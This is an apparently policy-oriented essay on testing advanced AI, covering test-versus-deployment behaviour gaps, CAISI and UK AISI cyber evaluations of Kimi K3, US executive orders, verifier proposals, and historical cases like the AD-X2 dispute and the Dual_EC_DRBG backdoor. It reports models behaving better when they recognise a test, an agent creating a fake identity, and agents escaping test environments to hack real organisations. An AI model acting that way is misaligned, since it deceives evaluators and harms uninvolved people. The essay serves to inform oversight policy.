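To find out how much this matters, evaluators need to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen did this at OpenAI for six models, looking at how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

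The opposite error, a model that looks safer in tests than it is, would be more dangerous. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests this can happen. The experiment gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

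This result seems to contradict OpenAI's, but the added line also hinted at the test's purpose, so the experiment is closer to OpenAI's experiment with stated purposes. The post describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison used one artificial task.

NBS could subtract a known bias from its readings of Newman's energy machine. An evaluator cannot do the same with an AI model without knowing how large the bias is and whether it makes the model look better or worse, and both may change with the next model. More realistic tests should help. In the third joint exercise, an agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number while describing the task as a simulation, and markers could not tell whether it would have done so for a real criminal.

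Physical products can also behave differently under test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a developer's honesty does not rule out the problem. Checking models in real use may also become harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

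### Measuring without physical units

Psychologists and doctors have long measured things that have no physical unit, such as intelligence and pain. Scores on intelligence tests, for example, help to predict school results. When doctors began using insulin, manufacturers could not measure its strength chemically, so they compared each batch's effect on animals with that of a common reference preparation. These examples are good reason to think that measurement does not require a physical unit like the kilogram, and Perrier and NIST both borrow from this tradition.

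Psychologists can often test questions on thousands of people, while NIST had 22 language models. Models from the same company or with similar training data may also share the same weaknesses. Costa cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made rankings unstable.

Tests designed for people also rely on certain abilities usually going together in people. Someone who can pass a medical examination, for example, can usually also notice that a parent has forgotten to mention the child's age. Evaluators cannot assume that the same abilities go together in a chatbot. NIST found that question writers' difficulty ratings for one science benchmark were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty for people too, but the finding is a good reason not to interpret a model's examination score as if it were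 a person's.

AI evaluators have one advantage over psychologists: they can give an identical copy of a model the same question a thousand times, without it remembering the earlier attempts. They can also compare a model's test results with its behavior in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. For the medical chatbot, doctors could review a random sample of real conversations and see whether unsafe advice was more common in versions with lower scores. If it was, the score would be useful even without a unit. But the company holds those conversations, so an outside evaluator would need its cooperation or a legal right to see them.

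## Who should test advanced AI systems, and with what powers

The company that makes an AI system controls most of the evidence about it, including unreleased models and records of real conversations. An outside tester therefore needs either the company's consent or a legal power to demand access. In the United States, CAISI, the AI unit of NIST, coordinates government testing of the most advanced models, and companies take part voluntarily.

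### A testing centre inside NIST

CAISI is the closest existing thing to a measurement institute for advanced AI. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), its tasks include testing whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, evaluating foreign models, and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

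CAISI also has to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This is awkward for a neutral tester, because a foreign regulator might want to use CAISI's results against an American company.

CAISI has since renegotiated the two original agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

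These agreements give CAISI much more access than an ordinary customer gets. According to NIST (2026), CAISI can use models before and after release, and the developers waive their terms of service so that it can try to defeat the safeguards. Developers also often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions matter because a model that refuses to write a program for attacking computers may still be able to write one. A test of the public version would mainly measure the refusal, which somebody may later find a way around.

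CAISI shares the results with the developer in confidence, much as a calibration laboratory reports to the customer who sent in the instrument. It also leads a taskforce of experts from other agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. The taskforce passes findings to national security agencies.

Buyers learn less from this arrangement than from NIST's face recognition tests, which name every developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that not all leading developers had signed one. The administration's AI Action Plan directs NIST to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. Setting aside the 2026 halt to CAISI's public reports, the public may therefore learn more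 about models whose makers never agreed to testing than about models whose makers did.

### A week with Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which it could not take the model back. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment comparing Kimi K3's cyberattack capabilities with those of the leading American models and GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for such attacks in June.

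The first of two tests described in CAISI (2026) used a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Each model had to turn each flaw into a working attack and got credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The best American models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

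The second test was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful models completed it in six and seven of ten.

The institutes showed 95% intervals on their main charts, and the gap to the American models is too large to be due to chance. If Kimi K3 could complete the most serious attack for 7% of such flaws, it would have had only about a 5% chance of failing on all 41. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain because, with 41 tasks, the 95% margin for a score of 32% could be as large as 14 points, though Kimi K3 also led on the network test.

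One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so its success rate against a well-defended company would probably be lower.

The institutes also placed the models on a common scale of hacking ability, using a statistical method similar to NIST's mixed models. On this scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Kimi K3's interval was wider than the others because the institutes placed it using the browser benchmark alone.

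The headline finding, that Kimi K3 was well behind the American models, could mislead someone who wants to know which model would help a criminal most. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from the weaker model. CAISI reports both facts, so a careful reader can work this out.

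These two institutes produced a useful answer in a week, before the model weights were due, whereas a referee test took NBS five months in 1986. They called the answer preliminary, and their testing was not an interlaboratory comparison like those for the kilogram. They published one joint set of results, so outsiders cannot tell whether each institute would have reached the same answer alone.

CAISI had also tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST reported that it was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025 but lagged behind the leading American ones. Evaluators can run such tests without an agreement with the developer, but only once the model is available.

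### Measurement institutes in Europe

European governments have divided this work differently. Britain put UK AISI in its science and technology ministry, not in NPL, the national measurement institute. NPL works on standards, as a partner in the AI Standards Hub with the Alan Turing Institute and BSI, the British standards body.

France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, evaluates AI systems itself and belongs to INESIA, a network of public bodies that the government set up in 2025 to evaluate AI and study its security. Germany's measurement institute, PTB, takes part in TEF-Health, a European project that gives developers places to test AI for medicine. Testing medical AI is closer to a measurement institute's traditional work than hacking tests are, because a medical AI system often interprets a physical measurement, such as a heart trace, that PTB already knows how to check.

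### A classified review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a second route for testing advanced models, in which NIST has only a minor part. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers one ability, hacking, and sets out a review in four steps:

1. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
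2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

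Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order bars using this section to create a licensing requirement. The agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the director of NIST. Even this consulting role was added late, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A May draft had also allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

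Thirty days is plenty for automated tests like those of Kimi K3, but it is a short time to find out what determined people can do with a new model. The developer may also still be changing the model during the review, so the government needs a way to confirm that the version on sale is the one it tested, as with the Aquella paint.

Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them, as with NIST's face photographs, and stops foreign hackers from using them as a guide. But outsiders also do not know what the tests measure or where the threshold is, so they cannot notice a badly chosen scoring formula, whereas they can with NIST's AI Technology Evaluation.

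The government has also kept the voluntary framework itself from the public. A White House official said it was complete by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

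The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

This secrecy affects developers unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows how the review works can prepare for it and plan its release dates.

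### One official sets the threshold and applies it

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and the access to catch mistakes. Liu also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can check whether a company deserved its early access.

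Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. Government agencies would still make the final decisions. The research centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money.

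But the centres depend on the government, and the NSA is part of the Department of Defense. An assessor that found fault with the NSA's threshold would be criticising a branch of the department that appointed it. The proposal protects assessors much better against pressure from companies than against pressure from officials. It would help if the assessors sent their findings to congressional committees with the necessary clearances as well as to the agencies.

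Combining the two roles is also less unusual than the objection suggests. NIST chooses the error measures for its face recognition tests and runs the tests itself, but critics can still challenge its choices because it publishes them. If the NSA has to keep its tests classified, a second group with access to them is the best available substitute for publication, which is a good reason to adopt some version of Liu's first proposal. The government could also follow her second proposal and say what kind of organisation qualifies as a trusted partner without revealing anything about the models.

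### Four possible testers

A government that wants more independent testing can give the work to several kinds of organisation. The table compares four of them.

| | Non-regulatory institute (CAISI) | Regulator (European Commission) | Licensed private verifiers | Assessors embedded in companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Own staff and other agencies' experts | Own staff and appointed experts | Varies; few qualified people so far | Specialist evaluators |
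| Access | By agreement | By law | By law, if legislators provide it | By agreement, inside the company |
| Publication | Often confidential | Limited by duties of confidentiality | Public summary, full report to an overseer | By the assessor, with some company redactions |
| Payment | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Common fund, in one proposal | Depends on the agreement |
| Power to stop a release | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model | None | None |

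The European Commission has the strongest legal position. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks, or to check whether the company complies with the law when the company's documents don't settle the question. It can demand access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine a company for refusing access.

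These powers mainly concern models on the European market, but a model can do damage before it reaches that market. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

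Licensed private verifiers are popular with American legislators. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that a public or independent body license and supervise these verifiers. A verifier's finding would apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, so a test of a chatbot that drafts emails would not count when an employer used the same model to screen job applicants.

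Several states have passed laws on verifiers, but most do not require anyone to use one. California's law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official designation as verifiers, and Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five verifiers. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028.

Embedded assessors, which Anthropic and OpenAI committed to in September 2026, are the newest of the four. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently within an agreed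 scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

#### Expertise and safe testing

Few people are qualified to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the leading developers or have friends who work there. Kalkar and colleagues worry that testers with the same background as the developers will overlook the same risks. They want verifiers to include specialists who know the settings where people use AI, such as hospitals, and to prove their skill in proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories.

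A tester also has to keep a dangerous model under control. UK AISI disclosed that during one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If an experienced government institute can lose control of a test, licensing many small private testers to run similar tests would create more places for such accidents. It would be safer to limit hacking tests to a few well-secured laboratories and let a wider range of verifiers test products such as medical chatbots, where a failed test harms nobody.

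#### Access

Embedded assessors probably have the best view of a company's work, because they can talk to staff and study models long before release. But they have this access only as long as the company allows it. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is too generous, because those examiners work for the government and the banks cannot send them away.

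The rules Kalkar and colleagues propose for licensed verifiers resemble the preparations for the test of Newman's energy machine. Before testing, the verifier would record the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needed. The supervising body would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the company still withheld something, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

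Letting a verifier say publicly that records are missing greatly reduces what a company gains by withholding them. Suppose a company has ten sets of safety records and one contains serious failures. If the verifier can only pass or fail what it receives, the company benefits from withholding that set.

Access problems can also arise outside the big AI laboratories. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When state auditors asked for data, the agency did not provide it completely or on time. Verifiers therefore need access to the developer as well, because a law that gave them access only to the organisation using a system would often fail.

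#### Publication and payment

No one can safely publish everything from these tests, because a report that explained exactly how a model broke into a network would help the next attacker. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and the supervising body, and publishing a statement of what the verifier tested, the overall result and its limits. This is a reasonable compromise, as long as the supervising body can check that the public statement matches the full report.

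Kalkar and colleagues would also have testers paid from a common fund with its own administrator, rather than directly by the companies being tested. Part of the fund would pay for second opinions on disputed findings. The pollution audits in Gujarat support both ideas, since auditors there reported more honestly under similar rules. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they would benefit if verifiers had a larger role. Even so, their proposals on access and payment are stricter than most of the laws states have passed.

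### Should the tester be able to punish?

Supporters of a non-regulatory institute argue that companies share more with a body that cannot punish them. CAISI's agreements are good evidence for this. Five leading developers have signed them, and developers regularly hand over unreleased models with safeguards removed. A company seems unlikely to volunteer such a model to an agency that could fine it for the results. A tester that finds a dangerous ability can also help the developer fix it before release, which may do more good than a fine afterwards.

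A company may refuse to have its systems tested, and the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that Executive Order 14409 leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Market pressure can sometimes fill these gaps. Suppose five products would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 in a public test, and buyers assume that any untested product would score the average of all untested products. At first that average is 50, so the makers of the two best products gain by taking the test. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the third maker now gains too. The average of the last two is 20, so the fourth maker also takes the test. Only the worst product remains untested, and buyers can infer that it is the worst. Something like this happens in face recognition, where buyers expect a NIST score.

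Buyers are much less likely to reward companies for doing well on hacking tests. They cannot do so if the results are confidential, and they might not care even if the results are public. A firm that buys an AI model to write software wants to know how well it writes software. If criminals use the same model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer, and most of them were never the developer's customers. Voluntary testing is therefore weakest for the kind of risk that CAISI concentrates on.

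#### The Anthropic letter

CAISI's lack of powers may not reassure companies much if the rest of the government can act on what CAISI learns. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

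The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. The government said that a trusted company had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official who similarly said the letter followed a failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

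The legal basis was uncertain too. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer sued. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

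A referee test would have suited this dispute well, because the main question was how much the method added to what attackers could already do with other models. A neutral laboratory could have given the same tasks to Fable 5, with and without the method, and to the rival models that Anthropic named. The results would have shown which side was exaggerating, though they would not have settled whether the government should act.

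The outside company's demonstration, not a CAISI test, reportedly prompted the letter. But CAISI belongs to the department that sent the letter, and the 2025 Commerce statement says that CAISI will work regularly with the bureau that administers export controls. A developer deciding what to show CAISI now has to consider that the Secretary of Commerce can also stop its sales, which could make developers more secretive.

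Fear of an export letter could also make companies more cooperative. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The timing suggests that Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, though OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. If companies take part because they fear such a letter, the tests are not really voluntary, and companies face the pressure of regulation without published rules or a clear right of appeal.

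#### Compelling access without judging

A law can require companies to cooperate with a tester without giving the tester power to punish them. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, which investigates air accidents in the United States, can demand records and testimony, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and a separate regulator decides what to do.

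Congress could require the largest AI developers to give CAISI access to new models before release. Congress could also let another body decide whether to delay a release, based on published criteria and subject to court review. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to this second power, calling for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

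If access were compulsory, companies might provide only what the law demands, and CAISI would probably lose some of the informal help it gets now. That loss seems worth accepting for the few models that could do the most damage, because a single refusal to allow testing of those models matters more than slightly less helpful staff. For ordinary products, voluntary tests with published results are cheaper and often work.

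### Bills in Congress

No law establishes CAISI, so an administration can rename it or change its tasks, as happened in 2025. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, just over 1% of NIST's laboratory budget.

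Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, said $20 million was not enough and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but he withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The amount depends mostly on what Congress wants CAISI to do. A small expert team could test a few models a year for hacking ability. Supervising a national system of private verifiers would be much more work, and NIST's long queues for cryptographic certificates show the risk of taking on such work with too few staff.

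Two federal proposals would create a system of licensed auditors for advanced AI models. In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft under which CAISI would license private organisations to audit the most advanced models twice a year for catastrophic risks. The draft would also override some state laws and protect the auditors from most lawsuits. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require similar checks every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. CAISI would develop the methods for these checks. Kalkar and colleagues still listed both as proposals in October.

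A Senate bill by Republican Todd Young, co-sponsored by Democrat Maria Cantwell, would establish CAISI in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Cantwell has since moved towards compulsory testing. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), under the principles she published on 7 October, NIST would set safety standards for advanced models. Government and private testers would then check the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards.

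An aide to the committee's Democrats suggested dividing the tests by subject. Government experts would test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, and private testers could examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Government testing makes sense for weapons because the testers need classified knowledge. The incident at UK AISI is a reason to be careful about leaving the other tests to private testers, because anyone who studies escapes has to be able to prevent them. Cantwell's principles leave the penalties for later negotiation. She was not involved in the separate bill that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said he was writing.

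## Keeping the tester independent of government and industry

A law could give CAISI more money and access to every new model, but the officials above it could still stop it from publishing results or dismiss its director. The Commerce Department did both to NBS in 1953, after the Bureau reported that a powder called AD-X2 did nothing for car batteries.

### A powder for dead batteries

As a lead-acid battery discharges, the active material on its plates turns into fine crystals of lead sulfate, and charging turns it back. If the battery is left discharged for a long time, the crystals grow and the battery becomes hard to charge. Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator from Oakland, California, sold AD-X2 as a cure for such "sulfated" batteries. He promised in his brochure that it would restore about 70% of discarded ones. His consultant was Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley professor who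 had co-written a standard textbook on chemical thermodynamics.

NBS had tested battery additives since 1919 and never found one that helped. According to NIST's official history, the Bureau's chemists found that AD-X2 was essentially a mixture of magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, common salts that earlier sellers had also used. In 1931 the Bureau had published a circular that condemned such products as a class. Ritchie objected that the Bureau had never tested his.

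The Bureau's rule against naming brands made this objection hard to answer. Its battery expert, George Vinal, tested AD-X2 in January 1949 but told nobody outside the Bureau. In 1950 the Bureau let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against false advertising, announce that AD-X2 had failed. NIST's history calls this a departure from policy but concludes that the Bureau followed its policy throughout.

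The announcement also made it easier to call the Bureau biased. Vinal had asked the same private group whether he should publish a new circular. Battery manufacturers, who stood to lose sales if drivers revived their old batteries, were meanwhile urging the Federal Trade Commission to act against Ritchie.

### The blind test of 1952

In most of its tests of AD-X2, the Bureau put the additive in some cells of a battery and left the others untreated as controls. This made the comparison fair, because cells in one battery have the same age and history. Individual cells still vary, so the Bureau needed many of them. It tested 126 batteries between March 1952 and May 1953.

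Allen Astin, the Bureau's new director, hoped to end the dispute with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. The Bureau treated half the batteries, chosen at random. Only Astin knew which ones, so the scientists taking the measurements could not favour either group, even unconsciously. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's representatives examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart.

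There are 252 ways to pick five batteries out of ten, so a panel that was guessing would have had a 0.4% chance of identifying all the treated ones. Success would have been strong evidence that the powder had an effect, but the panel's failure was weaker evidence that it had none, because the panel could have missed a small effect.

The Bureau reported "no beneficial effect", so critics could reply that a different test might find one. It could have given an upper limit on the benefit. If, for example, the treated batteries had held 0.5% more charge than the untreated ones, with a 95% margin of error of 2 percentage points, the benefit would probably be no more than 2.5%, which few drivers would notice.

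Ritchie rejected the result because of a change to the plan that nobody had put in writing, which he called "a ruinous deviation". His procedure required staff to replace some of the acid with water whenever a battery's acid became too dense. The powder made the acid slightly denser, so staff might have had to do this only for treated batteries, which would have made the comparison unfair. Astin thought they had agreed to raise the density limit and handle every battery on a charging line the same way.

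The National Bureau of Standards (NBS) was right about the science, but Ritchie could not have made this objection if he had signed the final test plan. NBS avoided this mistake when it tested Newman's energy machine in 1986 by first filing its plan in court.

### A rival result from MIT

In December 1952 the staff of the Senate's small business committee released the results of AD-X2 tests by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The press release included a commentary by Keith Laidler, a chemist who had worked for Ritchie, saying that MIT had shown AD-X2 to be valuable "beyond reasonable doubt". The release left out a comment by James Beattie, one of the MIT team, that he could not connect the effects with any benefit in normal use.

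MIT had used very dilute acid, of a kind found only in nearly flat batteries. When the Bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of eight findings, that treated cells produced smaller bubbles while charging. An ordinary mixture of the two salts had the same effect. The two laboratories had mostly measured different things, so careful readers could have reconciled their reports, but the newspapers told the public that two eminent laboratories disagreed.

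### The dismissal of Allen Astin

The Post Office, which could cut off the mail of fraudulent businesses, had held a hearing on AD-X2 in October 1952. On 24 February 1953 it stopped Ritchie's mail. The order lasted three days, until the Postmaster General suspended it at the request of Sinclair Weeks, the Secretary of Commerce in President Eisenhower's new administration. Weeks had been a director of a company whose worn-out battery had worked again after treatment with AD-X2.

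Weeks asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate. On 4 March Sheaffer ordered the Bureau to stop giving the public any information about battery additives while the department studied the matter. A Commerce official told the Bureau's head of publications to burn every copy of its 1951 report on additives. They agreed to lock the copies away instead, and the Bureau's photographer duplicated the data.

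On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin to resign. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau was not objective enough because "they discount entirely the play of the market place". He also argued, more convincingly, that a mistake by a government laboratory could destroy a small firm that couldn't afford to fight it. But this is a reason to have somebody else check the laboratory's work, which Astin had already proposed to Weeks in writing without receiving an answer.

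The protest was fast and well organised. Scientific societies issued statements, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. Many of them worked on weapons, and the head of the weapons programme warned that losing them would set back the country's guided missiles. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the Bureau's work on AD-X2, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on during the review. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before the resignation was due to take effect.

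### Satisfied customers as evidence

At the Senate hearings in June, Ritchie's best evidence was his customers, some of whom managed large vehicle fleets and had ordered AD-X2 repeatedly. The committee's chairman, Edward Thye, kept telling Astin that these people "can't be all fools".

Customers could reasonably have believed that AD-X2 worked even if it did nothing. The instructions on the packet told them to clean the terminals and charge the battery slowly, which helps many weak batteries with or without a powder. Suppose such care alone revives 60% of them. Out of 1,000 customers, 600 would see a weak battery recover after they added AD-X2, and none could know that the powder had contributed nothing. Astin told the senators that if the Bureau had treated all its batteries instead of half, it would have had the same experience as the customers. He said a fleet manager could learn something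 by treating half the fleet's batteries, but nobody had done so.

Martin (2025) writes in *Political currents* that Astin and the senators disagreed mainly about whether to use laboratory or field tests. Astin considered laboratory tests more practical because he could control the conditions. The senators thought only ordinary use could show whether a product worked. Their question about the customers was reasonable, and Astin did not answer it well. The Bureau's scientists had several explanations, but he would speak only about what he knew for certain.

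The Bureau later ran a small field experiment. In 1953 it treated three of six cells in its own power supply, and after ten and a half years their average capacity was 3.5% of the untreated cells' average. With only six cells, even the most lopsided ranking would happen by chance one time in 20, so this is weak evidence that additives do harm. Having such a test under way before the hearings would still have been useful.

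### A political victory

The Post Office cancelled the fraud order on 20 August 1953, and Weeks reinstated Astin a day later. The Academy did not give its verdict on AD-X2 until 30 October. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) quotes the committee's findings that the Bureau's tests were "excellent" and that the additive was "without merit".

The verdict therefore did not save Astin, and the Post Office still dropped the case. To keep the order in force, the Post Office needed proof that Ritchie had meant to deceive people, but he had a Berkeley professor's endorsement and may well have believed in his product. The Federal Trade Commission brought its own case in 1954 and dismissed it two years later, after an examiner found that the customers' testimony balanced the scientific evidence.

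Martin concludes that the scientists won a political and institutional victory without persuading the senators on the facts. The order of events supports him. Secretary Weeks backed down under pressure from threatened resignations, hostile newspapers and Bronk's refusal, while the Senate committee still considered the question of AD-X2 open. Astin's courteous manner also helped the scientists. He remained director until 1969.

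The victory had limits. As far as NIST's historian could determine, the department never lifted its ban on distributing the reports. A second review led to the transfer of 2,000 weapons staff to the armed forces, and the Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products. Ending these tests removed a cause of political trouble, but nobody else could provide the service with the same authority.

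### A random-number standard with a possible back door

Pressure can also come from an expert partner whose advice a standards body is used to accepting. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers use to make secret keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

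The method uses two published points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and repeats two steps:

1. It calculates *s*P and takes one coordinate of the result as its new secret number, *t*.
2. It calculates *t*Q and releases most of one coordinate as its random output.

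This is secure only if nobody knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Someone who does know it can work backwards from the output. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate, so there are about 65,000 possible values of *t*Q to try. Multiplying the right one by *d* gives

*d*(*t*Q) = *t*(*d*Q) = *t*P,

which reveals the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output. Whoever chose P and Q could easily have chosen them so as to know *d*.

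Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out publicly in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone, because nobody can tell from the points alone whether somebody kept *d*. NIST left the method in the standard. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but products that needed government validation had to use the published ones. Emails that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where Q came from. A contractor replied that the NSA had rejected generating the point in a way that outsiders could check.

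In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that secret NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. The newspaper did not publish the memos, and the NSA has never admitted to a back door. Its research director wrote in 2015 only that the agency should have stopped supporting the method once researchers found the problem. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for refusing to let people check the points.

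A back door can also serve people other than its maker. The network equipment company Juniper used the same method with a different Q. In 2015 it disclosed that someone had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another, probably to decrypt customers' traffic.

### What the 2014 review changed

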